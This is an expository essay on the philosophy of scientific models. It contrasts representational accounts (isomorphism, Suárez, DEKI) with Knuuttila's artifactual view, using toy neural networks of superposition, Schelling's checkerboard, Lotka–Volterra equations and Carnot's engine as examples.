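# Models as epistemic artifacts and what researchers learn from toy neural networks

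## Scientific models, their targets and small neural networks

A scientific model is an object, a set of equations or a computer program that researchers study to learn about something else, which philosophers of science call the target system. Engineers test a small wooden car in a wind tunnel to learn about full-size cars. Ecologists use the Lotka–Volterra equations, which track the numbers of a predator and its prey, to learn about animal populations. Researchers use models because the target is often too large or too complicated to study directly.

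Philosophers disagree about why scientific models give us knowledge. Most who have written on the question hold that models do so by representing their targets more or less accurately. In *Modelling and representing*, Tarja Knuuttila (2011) proposes instead that models are artifacts that people build with certain questions in mind and learn from by working on them. Artificial intelligence research is a good test case for the two views, because some researchers train very small neural networks in the hope of understanding very large ones.

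### Idealization and the puzzle it poses

Almost every model simplifies or distorts its target on purpose, which is called idealization. In the encyclopedia article *Models in Science*, Frigg and Hartmann distinguish two kinds. Aristotelian idealization leaves out properties the modeler considers irrelevant, as when a model of the solar system describes only the planets' positions. Galilean idealization adds something false, as when the same model represents the planets as perfect spheres. Toy models take both to an extreme, keeping only a handful of factors and distorting those as well.

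The economist Thomas Schelling's checkerboard is a standard toy model. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), Schelling used dimes and pennies as households of two groups to study how individual choices about neighbors add up across a town. A household stays where it is if enough of the coins around it match its own kind, say a third of them. Otherwise the player moves it to an empty square where enough of them do. After several rounds the board usually settles into large blocks of a single coin, although any household would stay put with two thirds of its neighbors from the other group. The player can then change the ratio of the groups or the share of like neighbors that each household demands, and run the board again. Schelling's earlier *Models of Segregation* (1969) lists both the ratio and the share among its variables.

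Unlike any real town, Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation has no rents, landlords or discriminatory laws, and moving is free. Social scientists still credit it with showing that a segregated map is poor evidence that residents strongly prefer segregation.

Frigg and Hartmann's article distinguishes learning about a model from learning about its target. Anyone with a checkerboard can check that the coins separate under the rule, but this is a fact about the model. Zhang later added economic variables in *A Dynamic Model of Residential Segregation* and worked out the long-run behavior mathematically, which is also knowledge of a model. A claim about Chicago needs a further step, which can be hard even when the model looks faithful. For example, engineers who tow a 1:100 model of a ship through water cannot multiply the resistance they measure by a hundred to get the ship's resistance,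 because the relation between the two is complicated and nonlinear and takes a separate study to find.

Researchers seem to learn a good deal from heavily idealized models, which is puzzling if models are informative because they represent their targets accurately. Knuuttila observes that idealizations and fictional entities appear to make models "hopelessly inaccurate and distorted representations of the world".

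One reply is that the inaccuracy is temporary, because modelers could in principle reverse each distortion and omission until the model matched its target. In *Deidealization*, Knuuttila and Morgan find this assumption in many philosophical theories. The reply works only if the target behaves more like the model as the target's properties approach the ideal. A puck on ice, for example, behaves more like a puck on a frictionless surface as the ice gets smoother. But some systems do not converge in this way, and some models stop working when modelers remove the distortion.

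Another reply is that a model's falsehoods concern only things that make no difference, so the model is still accurate about what matters. This works for a gas model that ignores the forces between molecules, because those forces hardly affect the pressure in ordinary conditions. It works less well for the checkerboard model, which leaves out rents and discriminatory laws even though both have plainly affected where people live.

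In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik goes further and argues that an idealization can help *because* it is false. The ideal gas law assumes molecules that have no size and exert no forces on one another. No gas consists of such molecules, but the assumption reveals a pattern that many gases share and that a more accurate description of any one gas would obscure with detail. Her opponents answer that the falsehood is a convenience and that any understanding comes from the true parts of the explanation. Potochnik notes that both sides agree that idealizations are valuable in explaining things and that an explanation must meet some standard of accuracy.

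### Layers, ReLU and training

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, a table of numbers called weights. Each row of the matrix produces one output by multiplying each input by the weight in the same position and adding the results. If the inputs are 1, 0 and 2, a row with the weights 1, 2 and −1 gives 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, and a row with the weights 0.5, −1 and 1 gives 0.5 + 0 + 2 = 2.5. The layer usually also adds a constant, called the bias, to each output.

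The next step applies a simple nonlinear function, in this case ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. In the example, −1 becomes 0 and 2.5 stays 2.5. Without this step, extra layers would add nothing, because two matrix multiplications in a row are equivalent to one. A unit that ends in such a function is called a neuron, and the number it produces is its activation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same sequence of multiplication, nonlinear function and second multiplication inside the transformer, the design that current chatbots use. The original transformer used ReLU as its nonlinear function in this sequence.

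A training algorithm sets the network's weights. It starts with random weights, runs examples through the network and scores the outputs with a loss, a number that grows as the outputs move away from the right answers. If the right answer is 1 and the network outputs 0.7, the squared-error loss is 0.3² = 0.09. The algorithm then adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and it repeats this process until the loss stops falling. Researchers can then print out every weight and still not know how the network does its task. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by studying the network's internal computations.

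### Features as directions

The activations of a layer with m units are m numbers, so they define a point in m-dimensional space. Interpretability researchers look in that space for features, which are properties of the input that the network encodes, such as "this text is in French". Features have proved hard to define strictly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions and lean toward a slightly circular one, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. This difficulty doesn't arise in the small networks they train, because each feature is one of the input variables, all of which the experimenters know in advance.

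Researchers usually work from the assumption that each feature has a direction in the space, an arrow starting from the origin. The layer's activations include the arrow for each active feature, scaled by the feature's strength, and these arrows add up. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen". Barez and colleagues regard the assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found representations that no single direction captures.

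To read a feature back from the activations, one takes their dot product with the feature's arrow, which means multiplying the two lists place by place and adding the results. For two arrows of length 1, the dot product is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Switching on one feature therefore does not change the reading of another that is orthogonal to it. A plane has room for two mutually orthogonal directions, and a space of m dimensions has room for m.

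If every feature lay along the axis of one neuron, researchers could interpret a network neuron by neuron. This partly works in some image-recognition networks, where certain neurons respond to curves and little else. Such neurons seem rare in large language models. Many neurons there are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

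A neuron can come to respond to more than one feature through a harmless rotation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, take two orthogonal features that lie along the axes of two neurons and rotate the pair by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the features are still orthogonal and no information is lost. The other cause is crowding. As *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, a layer with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron.

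### Five features in two dimensions

This crowding is called superposition. A layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not orthogonal. For example, five arrows of length 1 can be drawn on a plane from a single point, 72 degrees apart, so that their tips form a regular pentagon. Each arrow stands for a feature that is either off (0) or on (1), and the plane stands for a layer with two units. The table gives the dot product for each feature, first when only feature 1 is on and then when features 1 and 3 are on.

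| Feature | Angle of arrow | Reading, only 1 on | After ReLU | Reading, 1 and 3 on | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the correct output is 1 followed by four zeros. The other four readings are interference, the error that an active feature causes in the outputs of others because their arrows overlap. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero and leaves feature 1's reading unchanged. The two readings of 0.31 remain, but a bias slightly below −0.31 would make them negative, so ReLU would remove them too, and feature 1 would still stand out clearly.

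The last two columns show the drawback of this arrangement. Features 1 and 3 are on, but feature 2, which is off, has the strongest reading. If all five features are on, the arrows cancel exactly, and the layer's activations are the same as when none is on. Rearranging the arrows would not avoid the overlap. Shi and colleagues give n(n − m)/m as a lower bound on the total squared overlap of n arrows of length 1 in m dimensions. For five arrows in a plane, the bound is 7.5, which the pentagon reaches.

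Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile therefore depends on how often features are active together, which depends on their sparsity. The sparsity S of a feature is the chance that it is zero on a given input. If S is 0.5 and the five features vary independently, two or more are active on 81 percent of inputs, and the pentagon is nearly useless. If S is 0.9, the figure falls to 8 percent.

A network can learn this trade-off through training. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with five features and two hidden units, and gave each feature a different importance, which is the weight of its errors in the loss. When the features were usually active, the network represented the two most important ones in orthogonal directions and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it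 kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

Features are more crowded in two dimensions than they would be in a large layer. The number of *almost* orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer with thousands of units could hold far more features than units, with only slight interference between any two. That would explain why neurons that respond to a single feature are rare in language models. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in those models as a hypothesis, and they cite work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons appear even though the network has enough neurons for all its features.

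Machine-learning researchers call any trained network a "model", which can obscure the fact that the network with five features is also a model in the philosophers' sense. It is a toy model whose target system is the large trained network, above all the language model. The two differ greatly. The small network's inputs are random numbers that don't represent anything, its features are independent of one another, and researchers chose their number. In a language model the features are unknown, and the purpose of the research is to find them. Elhage and colleagues write that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

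Like Schelling's coins, their experiment raises the question of whether researchers learn from the small network because it resembles the large one or because they can easily manipulate and inspect it. The small network has sparse features and overlapping directions like those inside a language model, and researchers can also set its sparsity, train it again in minutes and inspect every arrow.

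## The argument against accurate representation

Knuuttila objects to the claim that models give us knowledge because they represent their targets. She does not deny that many models represent their targets, or that some do it well. Many philosophers of science would say that a network with five features can teach us about a language model because it represents the language model, at least in some respects. Knuuttila argues that this kind of explanation is either false of many models or nearly empty, depending on what "represents" means.

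Her argument is a dilemma. She does not number its steps, but they are roughly these:

1. Anyone who says that models give knowledge because they represent owes an account of what representing is.
2. The account either mentions only the model and the target, or it also mentions the people who use the model and their purposes.
3. If it mentions only the model and the target, it gets scientific practice wrong, because many models that scientists use as representations fail its test.
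4. If it also mentions users, it may fit scientific practice, but the users' purposes then do most of the work, and "because they represent" explains little.
5. So representation does not explain, in general, why models give knowledge.

### Shared structure

Isomorphism is the most exact version of the idea that a model and its target have something in common. In mathematics, a structure is a collection of objects and the relations among them. Two structures are isomorphic if their objects pair off one to one so that a relation holds among objects in one structure exactly when the matching relation holds among their partners in the other. For example, three dots in a row on a strip of paper are isomorphic to three towns along a road. Pairing the middle dot with the middle town and each outer dot with a different outer town preserves the relation "lies between".

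On the simplest structural account, a model represents a target if and only if the two are isomorphic. This would explain how people can learn about one thing by studying another, since whatever follows from the arrangement of dots on a map also follows for the towns they stand for. Knuuttila calls such accounts strong because a single relation settles both whether a model represents its target and whether it does so successfully. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016), few philosophers have explicitly defended the account in this bare form, but its failures explain why later versions take the form they do.

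One problem with isomorphism is that it runs in both directions. If the dots on a strip of paper are isomorphic to the towns, the towns are isomorphic to the dots, yet nobody would call the towns a representation of the paper. Every structure is also isomorphic to itself, but few things represent themselves. Another problem is that isomorphism doesn't pick out a single target. A pendulum has the same mathematical structure as an electric circuit with a capacitor and a coil, so an equation that fits one fits the other. Only the people using the equation can decide which one it describes. Mathematicians studied Hilbert spaces before physicists used them in quantum mechanics. If isomorphism were enough for representation, those mathematicians would have been representing quantum systems without knowing it.

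The account also doesn't allow a model to misrepresent its target. J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, with electrons scattered through a ball of positive charge, was wrong, but it was still a model of the atom. On the simplest structural account, it did not represent the atom at all, because its structure differs from the atom's. The same is true of any idealized model whose distortions keep its structure from matching its target's.

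Similarity is a looser relation than isomorphism, but defining representation by similarity has the same problems and one more. Any two things are similar in some respect, so everything would represent everything unless the definition counted only relevant similarities. Even this restriction is not enough, as a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows. An ant crawling across the sand happens to leave a trail that looks like Winston Churchill. The trail may look very much like him, but the ant has never seen Churchill and has not drawn him.

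Structuralists have responded by requiring a less strict mapping between model and target. A homomorphism can map several objects in one structure to a single object in the other, and a partial isomorphism leaves open whether some of the relations hold. These changes help with models that leave things out, but less with models that distort, such as statistical mechanics models with infinitely many particles. They also don't establish which structure represents the other, and Andreas Bartels, who defends homomorphism, adds a separate mechanism to connect the model to its target.

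Knuuttila also raises a difficulty about evidence. Even where a model and its target share a structure, researchers usually cannot compare the two directly, because the target's structure is what they are trying to find out. They can check whether the model's results fit the data, but a fit is much weaker evidence than a direct comparison would be. Interpretability research is an extreme case, since nobody has a list of a language model's features to match with the five in the small network.

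### Users and purposes

The obvious remedy is to include the people who use the model. On Ronald Giere's later view, an agent uses a model to represent part of the world for some purpose, and specifies the respects in which the two are supposed to be similar. Mauricio Suárez, in *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation* (2004), goes further. He gives up the search for a defining relation and states only two necessary conditions. A model represents a target only if its "representational force" points to the target, meaning that the model leads informed users to think of that target, and only if the model allows those users to draw specific inferences about the target.

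Representational force depends on use, so a spiral staircase can stand for a spring in one setting and for DNA in another. The inference condition excludes arbitrary labels. Suárez imagines declaring that the paper he is writing on is the sea and two pens are ships. Anyone who moves the pens around can infer that the ships' courses may cross and that the ships may collide. He could as easily declare that the pens are the sea and the paper is the ships, but nobody could learn about collisions from that.

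Accounts like these avoid the failures of isomorphism. Users' intentions determine what a model represents and make the relation run from model to target, and because users can be mistaken, a model can misrepresent. But in Knuuttila's view, this leaves representation "deprived of much of its explanatory content".

Under Suárez's conditions, part of what it means for a model to represent a target is that people can draw inferences about the target from the model. It is then close to circular to say that they can draw those inferences *because* the model represents the target. This would not trouble Suárez, who calls his approach deflationary and compares it with theories on which truth has no hidden nature for philosophers to discover. He requires a model to have an internal structure that supports the inferences, but he leaves open what that structure has to be like. Knuuttila leans toward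 the deflationary view, but she objects that people who accept it gain little by citing representation to explain why models are informative.

Giere can add that a representation succeeds when the intended similarity really holds. Knuuttila replies that this test still depends on users, who choose which respects matter and how close a match must be. Her reply is weaker than it looks, because users decide which similarities to claim but not whether those claims are true. She has a stronger case against philosophers who argue that any successful model must be similar to its target in some way, since that claim is too weak to explain anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related criticism of Giere. In his account, agents and their intentions do most to make something a representation, which leaves similarity as one style of representing among others, or as a standard of accuracy.

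### Models that represent and still mislead

The philosopher Guilherme Sanches de Oliveira reaches the same conclusion with a shorter argument in *Representationalism Is a Dead End* (2021). Lorenzo Sartori's *Representation and Artefactualism* (2026) summarizes the argument in order to answer it. Defenders of the representational view claim that models are representations and that modeling is a source of knowledge for that reason. They have to allow that some models misrepresent, or they repeat the mistake of the isomorphism account. But then a model can meet every requirement for representing a target and still mislead people about it, so representing the target cannot be what makes the model valuable.

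For example, physicists today would rely on the quantum-mechanical model, not Thomson's, to learn what atoms are like. Both models represent the atom, so representation cannot explain the difference.

This version is stronger than Knuuttila's because it doesn't depend on the account of representation being thin. Philosophers can add as many conditions as they like, but if those conditions allow for misrepresentation, a model that meets them all may still be wrong. One could reply that models are valuable when they represent *accurately*. Sanches de Oliveira answers that the same choice arises again, since a definition of accuracy must also either mention users or leave them out.

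### The DEKI account

Sartori replies in defense of the DEKI account of representation, whose name stands for denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. Frigg and Nguyen (2018) set out the account for material models in *The turn of the valve*, building on work by Nelson Goodman and Catherine Elgin.

In this account a model is an object together with an interpretation, which gives some of the object's properties a meaning. Frigg and Nguyen's example is the Phillips–Newlyn machine, a system of pipes and tanks that economists used as a model of a national economy. Under the interpretation, the water is money, and a liter of it is a certain sum. A model M represents a target T if and only if it meets four conditions:

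1. **Denotation.** M refers to T, as a name refers to its bearer.
2. **Exemplification.** M has certain properties P₁, …, Pₙ, under its interpretation, and refers to them, which makes them stand out for its users.
3. **Keying-up.** M comes with a key, a rule that translates P₁, …, Pₙ into a set of properties Q₁, …, Qₘ, which may be the same ones.
4. **Imputation.** M's users ascribe at least one of Q₁, …, Qₘ to T.

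A scale model shows how the conditions work together. Nguyen and Frigg, in *Scientific Representation* (2022), describe a shipbuilder choosing a new engine for an ocean liner, the SS *Monterey*. She needs to know how much the water will resist the hull at the speed the owners want, so she builds a small model of the ship and tows it through a tank. The model denotes the *Monterey* because she uses it to stand for that ship. It exemplifies its own shape and the resistance she measures, but not its color or price, just as a swatch in a curtain shop exemplifies its fabric but not its country of origin.

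The next step is to apply the key, which converts measurements on the model into values for the ship. Suppose the scale is again 1:100. Naval engineers use rules that William Froude worked out in the nineteenth century. Speed goes up by the square root of the scale, so towing the model at 1 meter per second corresponds to sailing the ship at 10. At corresponding speeds, the resistance from making waves goes up by the cube of the scale, so 1 newton on the model becomes about a million newtons on the ship. Friction between the water and the hull follows a different law, and engineers calculate it separately. The shipbuilder adds the two together, imputes the total to the *Monterey*, and chooses an engine to match.

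None of the four conditions requires the model to be similar to its target. The shipbuilder's model has the shape of the ship, but the key does not ascribe the model's resistance to the ship unchanged. Sartori also counts measuring devices as representations, and litmus paper is a clearer case. A chemist reads a solution's acidity from the paper's color, which is not similar to acidity in any relevant way. Sometimes the key changes nothing, as when biologists ascribe the double helix of Watson and Crick's model directly to DNA. If they are right, the model and the molecule share that property, but other models can be accurate without such a match.

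The account also separates representing from representing accurately. Sartori defines a model as accurate about certain properties if it meets the four conditions, with a suitable key, and the target has the properties that users impute to it. Nguyen and Frigg imagine that the shipbuilder has no plans or measurements of the liner and uses an empty barrel as her model. The barrel represents the ship because she uses it to stand for the ship and draws conclusions about the ship from it, but it does so inaccurately because the ship has neither the shape nor the resistance that she infers from the barrel.

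### Does representation explain anything?

Sartori summarizes Knuuttila and Sanches de Oliveira's objection as the claim that representation is "inert", meaning that it does not help explain why models succeed. He rejects this claim for three reasons.

He first argues that an account can mention users without letting them decide everything. The shipbuilder decides what her model stands for, but she does not decide how strongly the water drags on it, and a model can exemplify only properties that it has. She also takes the key from fluid mechanics rather than inventing it. In science, what counts as a relevant property or a sensible key depends mostly on the state of a discipline and little on one person's aims.

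Sartori also grants that being a representation does not guarantee success, but he thinks the four conditions still help to explain success by dividing it into parts that can be examined separately. Suppose the *Monterey* turns out to be too slow with its new engine. The model's hull may have been too rough, so that it exemplified the wrong resistance. The key may have been wrong because the shipbuilder scaled the friction by the rule for waves. Or she may have measured the resistance of an empty ship and imputed it to a loaded one. Each mistake has a different remedy, and calling the model a poor likeness or a poor tool does not identify which mistake was made.

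Sartori sees no dilemma about accuracy. People choose which properties to ascribe to a target, but their choice does not determine whether the target has them. Someone may declare a pencil a model of the universe, but without a suitable key it will be a bad model whatever that person believes.

Given these replies, Knuuttila's argument succeeds against accounts that define representation by similarity or isomorphism alone. Those accounts can't explain why a model represents its target and not the reverse, or how a model can misrepresent its target, and looser mappings solve only part of these problems. The argument is much weaker against DEKI. Its premise is that once an account of representation includes users, too little else remains in it to explain anything. The model ship is a counterexample, because the measured resistance and the scaling rules are both part of how the model represents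 the *Monterey*, and together they explain how the shipbuilder can get the right answer.

Sanches de Oliveira shows that representing a target is not enough to give knowledge of it. But representation can help explain how someone gained knowledge without guaranteeing that knowledge. Witnesses sometimes lie, but a jury that learns the truth from an honest witness has still learned it from testimony. Similarly, a shipbuilder who gets the right answer from her model has learned it from a representation, even though the barrel, also a representation, would have misled her.

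Sartori, in turn, accepts that many useful models do not represent anything. Plans for a ship not yet built denote no ship, and biologists sometimes use an organism just to practice techniques that they will later apply to another species. He therefore rejects Frigg and Nguyen's earlier statement that we must understand how models represent in order to understand how we learn about the world from them. Knuuttila accepts that many models do represent, so the two now disagree about how much representation explains when a model does represent, rather than about whether models represent.

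DEKI's weak point is the key it requires a model to have. A shipbuilder who multiplied every measurement by a hundred would have a key too, and her model would still represent the *Monterey*. Sartori's definition of accuracy requires a proper key but includes no way to recognize one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related objection by Jared Millson and Mark Risjord, who argue that DEKI cannot distinguish justified inferences about a target from unjustified ones.

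Sartori answers that no theory of representation could fully justify a claim about the target, because some of the evidence always lies outside the model, in tested theories, other models and data. Knuuttila, from the other side of the debate, had made nearly the same point in 2011, when she asked what evidence there could be for a model's correctness beyond what modelers have built into it, the results it gives and its connections to other knowledge.

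The small networks are a harder case than the ship because shipbuilders have a tested key from fluid mechanics, and interpretability researchers have nothing comparable. The network with five features denotes larger networks and clearly exemplifies superposition. But Elhage and colleagues express doubt about generalizing from it, which in DEKI's terms amounts to lacking a key. DEKI is useful for identifying this gap, but it does not provide the key.

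DEKI also does little to explain why researchers learn so much while they are still building a model and changing its settings, before they impute anything to a target. Knuuttila's own account, which lists five features of models as tools, is largely about that stage.

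## How Knuuttila says models yield knowledge

Knuuttila has worked on her account for more than twenty years, starting with the parser, a computer program that labels the words in a sentence with their grammatical roles, such as subject or verb. In *A Parser as an Epistemic Artefact*, Knuuttila and Voutilainen (2002) used it as an example of something that scientists call a model but that the dominant philosophical theory of models did not properly recognize. They called it an epistemic artifact, an object that people make to gain knowledge. Such an object makes sense only in light of how people use it, and it has a material form that more than one person can inspect. It can also become an object of study itself, as when a parser's makers try to work out why it mislabels a sentence.

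The idea that scientists learn from models by building and manipulating them comes from Margaret Morrison and Mary Morgan, who in 1999 described models as instruments that mediate between theory and data. In *Models, representation, and mediation* (2005), Knuuttila added that people can manipulate a model only if it has some material form: "without materiality, mediation is empty". Her 2011 paper, which contains the dilemma about representation, also lists five features that make models useful as tools.

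Later papers defend the claim that even mathematical models are concrete. Frigg and Nguyen treat a mathematical model as an imagined object that the equations describe, much as the text of a novel describes its characters. Knuuttila (2017), in *Imagination extended and embedded*, replies that scientists share the equations, not one another's imaginings, so the equations are part of the model. She finds it hard to picture Schelling's checkerboard as a town, and regards it as closer to a demonstration than to a depiction of an imaginary place. Her review *Artifactual Approach to Modeling* (2024) says that such approaches all loosen "the representational bind", her name for the hold of the representational view.

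### How a model works as a tool

Four of the five features concern how people get results from a model: constrained design, non-transparent means of representation, orientation to results, and concrete manipulability. The fifth, distributed justification, concerns the reasons for believing those results. Knuuttila (2020) discusses the Lotka–Volterra equations at length in *Models, Fictions and Artifacts*, and they can illustrate the first four features.

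Constrained design means limiting a model on purpose so that a particular question can be studied with it. The mathematician Vito Volterra wanted to know whether the dependence of predators and prey on each other could by itself make their numbers rise and fall. Ecologists of his time often attributed such fluctuations to changes in the environment. Volterra had no interest in depicting any particular sea. He described a hypothetical system that contained only "the intrinsic phenomena due to the voracity and fertility of the co-existing species". If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, their rates of change are:

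dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = cxy − ky

The prey multiply at rate a, and predators eat them at rate bxy, which depends on how often the two species meet. The predators multiply in proportion to the same meetings and die at rate k. The solutions are cycles in which abundant prey feed a growing predator population, the predators eat most of the prey and then starve, and the prey recover. The equations don't include weather, so the cycles must come from the interaction between the species.

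Some philosophers compare omissions like these to the controls in an experiment, which keep other causes from interfering with the ones under study. Knuuttila accepts part of this but objects that it assumes modelers already know which causes matter. Assumptions also tend to produce a result jointly, so it can be hard to tell which of them are responsible. In Volterra's equations, for example, prey without predators would multiply forever. If the equations also limit the number of prey, as any real sea does, the cycles die away and the populations settle at constant levels. The lasting cycles therefore depend on the assumption of unlimited growth, even though it looks like a harmless simplification.

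Modelers also have to choose what to build with, such as equations, diagrams, computer code or wood. Philosophers often assume that this choice makes little difference because the same structure can be expressed in many ways. Knuuttila answers that no means of representation is transparent, since each makes some inferences easy and others hard. Consider a game in which two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. It is much easier to play on this grid:

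| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three numbers do, so the game has the same abstract structure as tic-tac-toe. But on the grid a player can see a threat that would otherwise take arithmetic to find. Knuuttila cites experiments by the psychologist Jiajie Zhang that found differences of this kind.

Volterra's differential equations made his system simple enough to solve but left out individual animals. Michael Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman later rebuilt the model as a program that tracks each animal, which lets researchers study local encounters but is harder to analyze. The two versions can also behave differently. In the equations, prey can recover from a population of a thousandth of an animal, whereas in a program that counts whole animals, a population that reaches zero is extinct.

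Knuuttila describes modeling as oriented to results because modelers often start from the behavior they want a model to produce and look for something that produces it. They tend to use what Paul Humphreys calls computational templates, which are equations or methods that researchers in many fields use because they know how to solve them. For instance, physicists developed the Ising model to study magnets, and others have since applied it to distant subjects such as social behavior. Volterra had wanted for decades to apply the mathematics of physics to biology and economics, and fluctuating populations gave him a good case to work on.

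A template saves work, but its assumptions may suit the original subject better than the new one. It can also reproduce a pattern without capturing what causes it. Knuuttila (2021), in *Epistemic artifacts and the modal dimension of modeling*, uses Weisberg's distinction between dynamical fidelity, in which a model's output matches a phenomenon, and representational fidelity, in which its internal structure matches the causes of the phenomenon. Modelers who work backward from an output aim for dynamical fidelity and may not achieve representational fidelity.

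Concrete manipulability allows modelers to find results they did not plan. Over a full cycle of Volterra's equations, the prey average k/c and the predators a/b. If the prey's growth rate is a = 1, the predators' death rate is k = 0.5, b = 0.1 and c = 0.01, the averages are 50 prey and 10 predators. If boats then catch both species at a rate of 0.2, the prey's growth rate falls to 0.8 and the predators' death rate rises to 0.7. The new averages are 70 prey and 8 predators, so fishing both species equally leaves more prey than before. This result is not obvious from the equations, but anyone can find it by changing two numbers and recalculating the averages. It also fits what happened in the Adriatic during the First World War, when fishing declined and predators made up a larger share of the catch.

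All of this takes place on paper or on a screen. Knuuttila borrows the phrase "paper tools" from the historian Ursula Klein, who studied the chemical formulas that Jöns Jacob Berzelius introduced in the nineteenth century. Chemists could try out different compositions for a substance by rearranging letters and numbers, and almost the only rule was that the quantities had to add up. Knuuttila connects this with cognitive science research on how people use external objects to think, such as when they multiply large numbers on paper.

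Manipulating a model also has limits. Modelers can vary only what they have made adjustable. Volterra's equations, for example, have no term for the age of a fish. In a large computer simulation, modelers may see that a change has an effect without being able to follow the steps that lead to it.

### Models as devices for answering questions

In her 2021 paper, Knuuttila reduces the account to two main elements, constrained construction and the representational tools that modelers use. She calls models "erotetic devices", from the Greek word for asking, because she sees a model as an artificial system of dependencies that modelers constrain to answer a scientific question. She thinks a model is connected to the world from the outset, because its makers take their question from research on the world and build existing knowledge into the model. Philosophers who hold a representational view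 instead start with the model and the world as separate things and ask what connects them.

This connection is weaker than it seems, because the four features describe how people get answers from a model but do not distinguish good answers from bad ones. An astrologer's chart, for example, is also an artifact that people build to answer questions about the world. It contains much accurate astronomy, and its users can change the date of birth and read off a new result. Knuuttila relies on distributed justification to separate good answers from bad ones.

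Knuuttila divides representational tools into modes and media. A mode is a system for expressing content, such as a language, a kind of diagram or a branch of mathematics. A medium is the material that carries the content. English, for example, is a mode that people can use in the medium of speech or ink on paper. Replacing Volterra's equations with a program that tracks individual animals changes the mode.

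How much the medium matters depends on the model. A mathematician loses nothing by moving an equation from a blackboard to a whiteboard, though few could work without some such surface. The San Francisco Bay model depends more on its medium, because it uses real water to reproduce the bay's tides and river flows in a basin of about an acre and a half. Tests with the model showed that a plan to dam the bay would be disastrous, and the dams were never built. A five-feature network and a language model share both a mode and a medium, since both consist of layers of weights and run on digital computers.

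Knuuttila also distinguishes internal representation, what the parts of a model mean within the model, from external representation, the model's relation to a real target. This distinction answers the objection that someone who avoids explaining models by representation should not rely on representational tools. Her example is the road sign for a dangerous turn. Anyone who knows traffic signs understands it even if it is lying in a warehouse, but it represents a particular turn only when someone puts it up beside one. Similarly, Volterra's x means a number of prey whether or not the equations describe any actual fish.

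The distinction is useful, but it is a weaker objection to DEKI than to older accounts, because DEKI already separates a model's interpretation from what the model denotes.

Interpretability researchers use "represent" in another sense. When they write that a network represents a feature as a direction, they are describing what its activations encode. What the activations encode doesn't depend on whether anyone uses the trained network as a model of another one.

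### Carnot's engine

Knuuttila and Boon (2011), in *How do models give us knowledge?*, argue that scientists construct new phenomena, concepts and theoretical principles in the course of building a model. Their example is the ideal heat engine that the French engineer Sadi Carnot described in 1824, when steam engines were improving quickly. Carnot asked whether there is a limit to the work an engine can get from a given amount of heat, and whether some other substance would do better than steam.

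Carnot left out the boiler, the valves and the friction. He kept a hot body, a cold body, and a cylinder of gas with a piston, which goes through four steps:

1. The cylinder touches the hot body. The gas takes in heat and expands slowly, pushing the piston out.
2. The cylinder touches neither body. The gas goes on expanding and cools to the temperature of the cold body.
3. The cylinder touches the cold body. The piston moves in slowly, and the gas gives off heat.
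4. The cylinder again touches neither body. The piston compresses the gas until it is as hot as at the start.

The gas does more work when it expands than it takes to compress it, because its pressure is higher when it is hot. The gas ends in its original state, so the extra work cannot have come from a change in the gas.

Steps 2 and 4 change the gas's temperature, cooling it before it meets the cold body, for example, so that it never touches a body at a different temperature. Carnot required this because an engine loses a chance to do work when heat passes straight from a hot object to a cold one without making anything expand. An engine that meets this condition can also run backward, using work to carry heat from the cold body to the hot one. No real engine meets it, because heat flows at a useful rate only between bodies at different temperatures. Carnot arrived at the new concept of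 a reversible engine by designing one.

Carnot then used this engine to answer his question. He thought of heat as caloric, an indestructible fluid that does work by falling from a hot body to a cold one, as water does in a mill. Suppose, in modern units, that his engine gets 300 joules of work from a certain fall of caloric and a rival engine gets 350 from the same fall. The rival can use 300 of its joules to run Carnot's engine backward, which returns all the caloric to the hot body. This leaves 50 joules of work and changes nothing else. The two engines could repeat this forever, producing unlimited work from nothing, which Carnot took to be impossible. Therefore no engine can do better than his, whatever substance it contains, and the limit depends only on the two temperatures.

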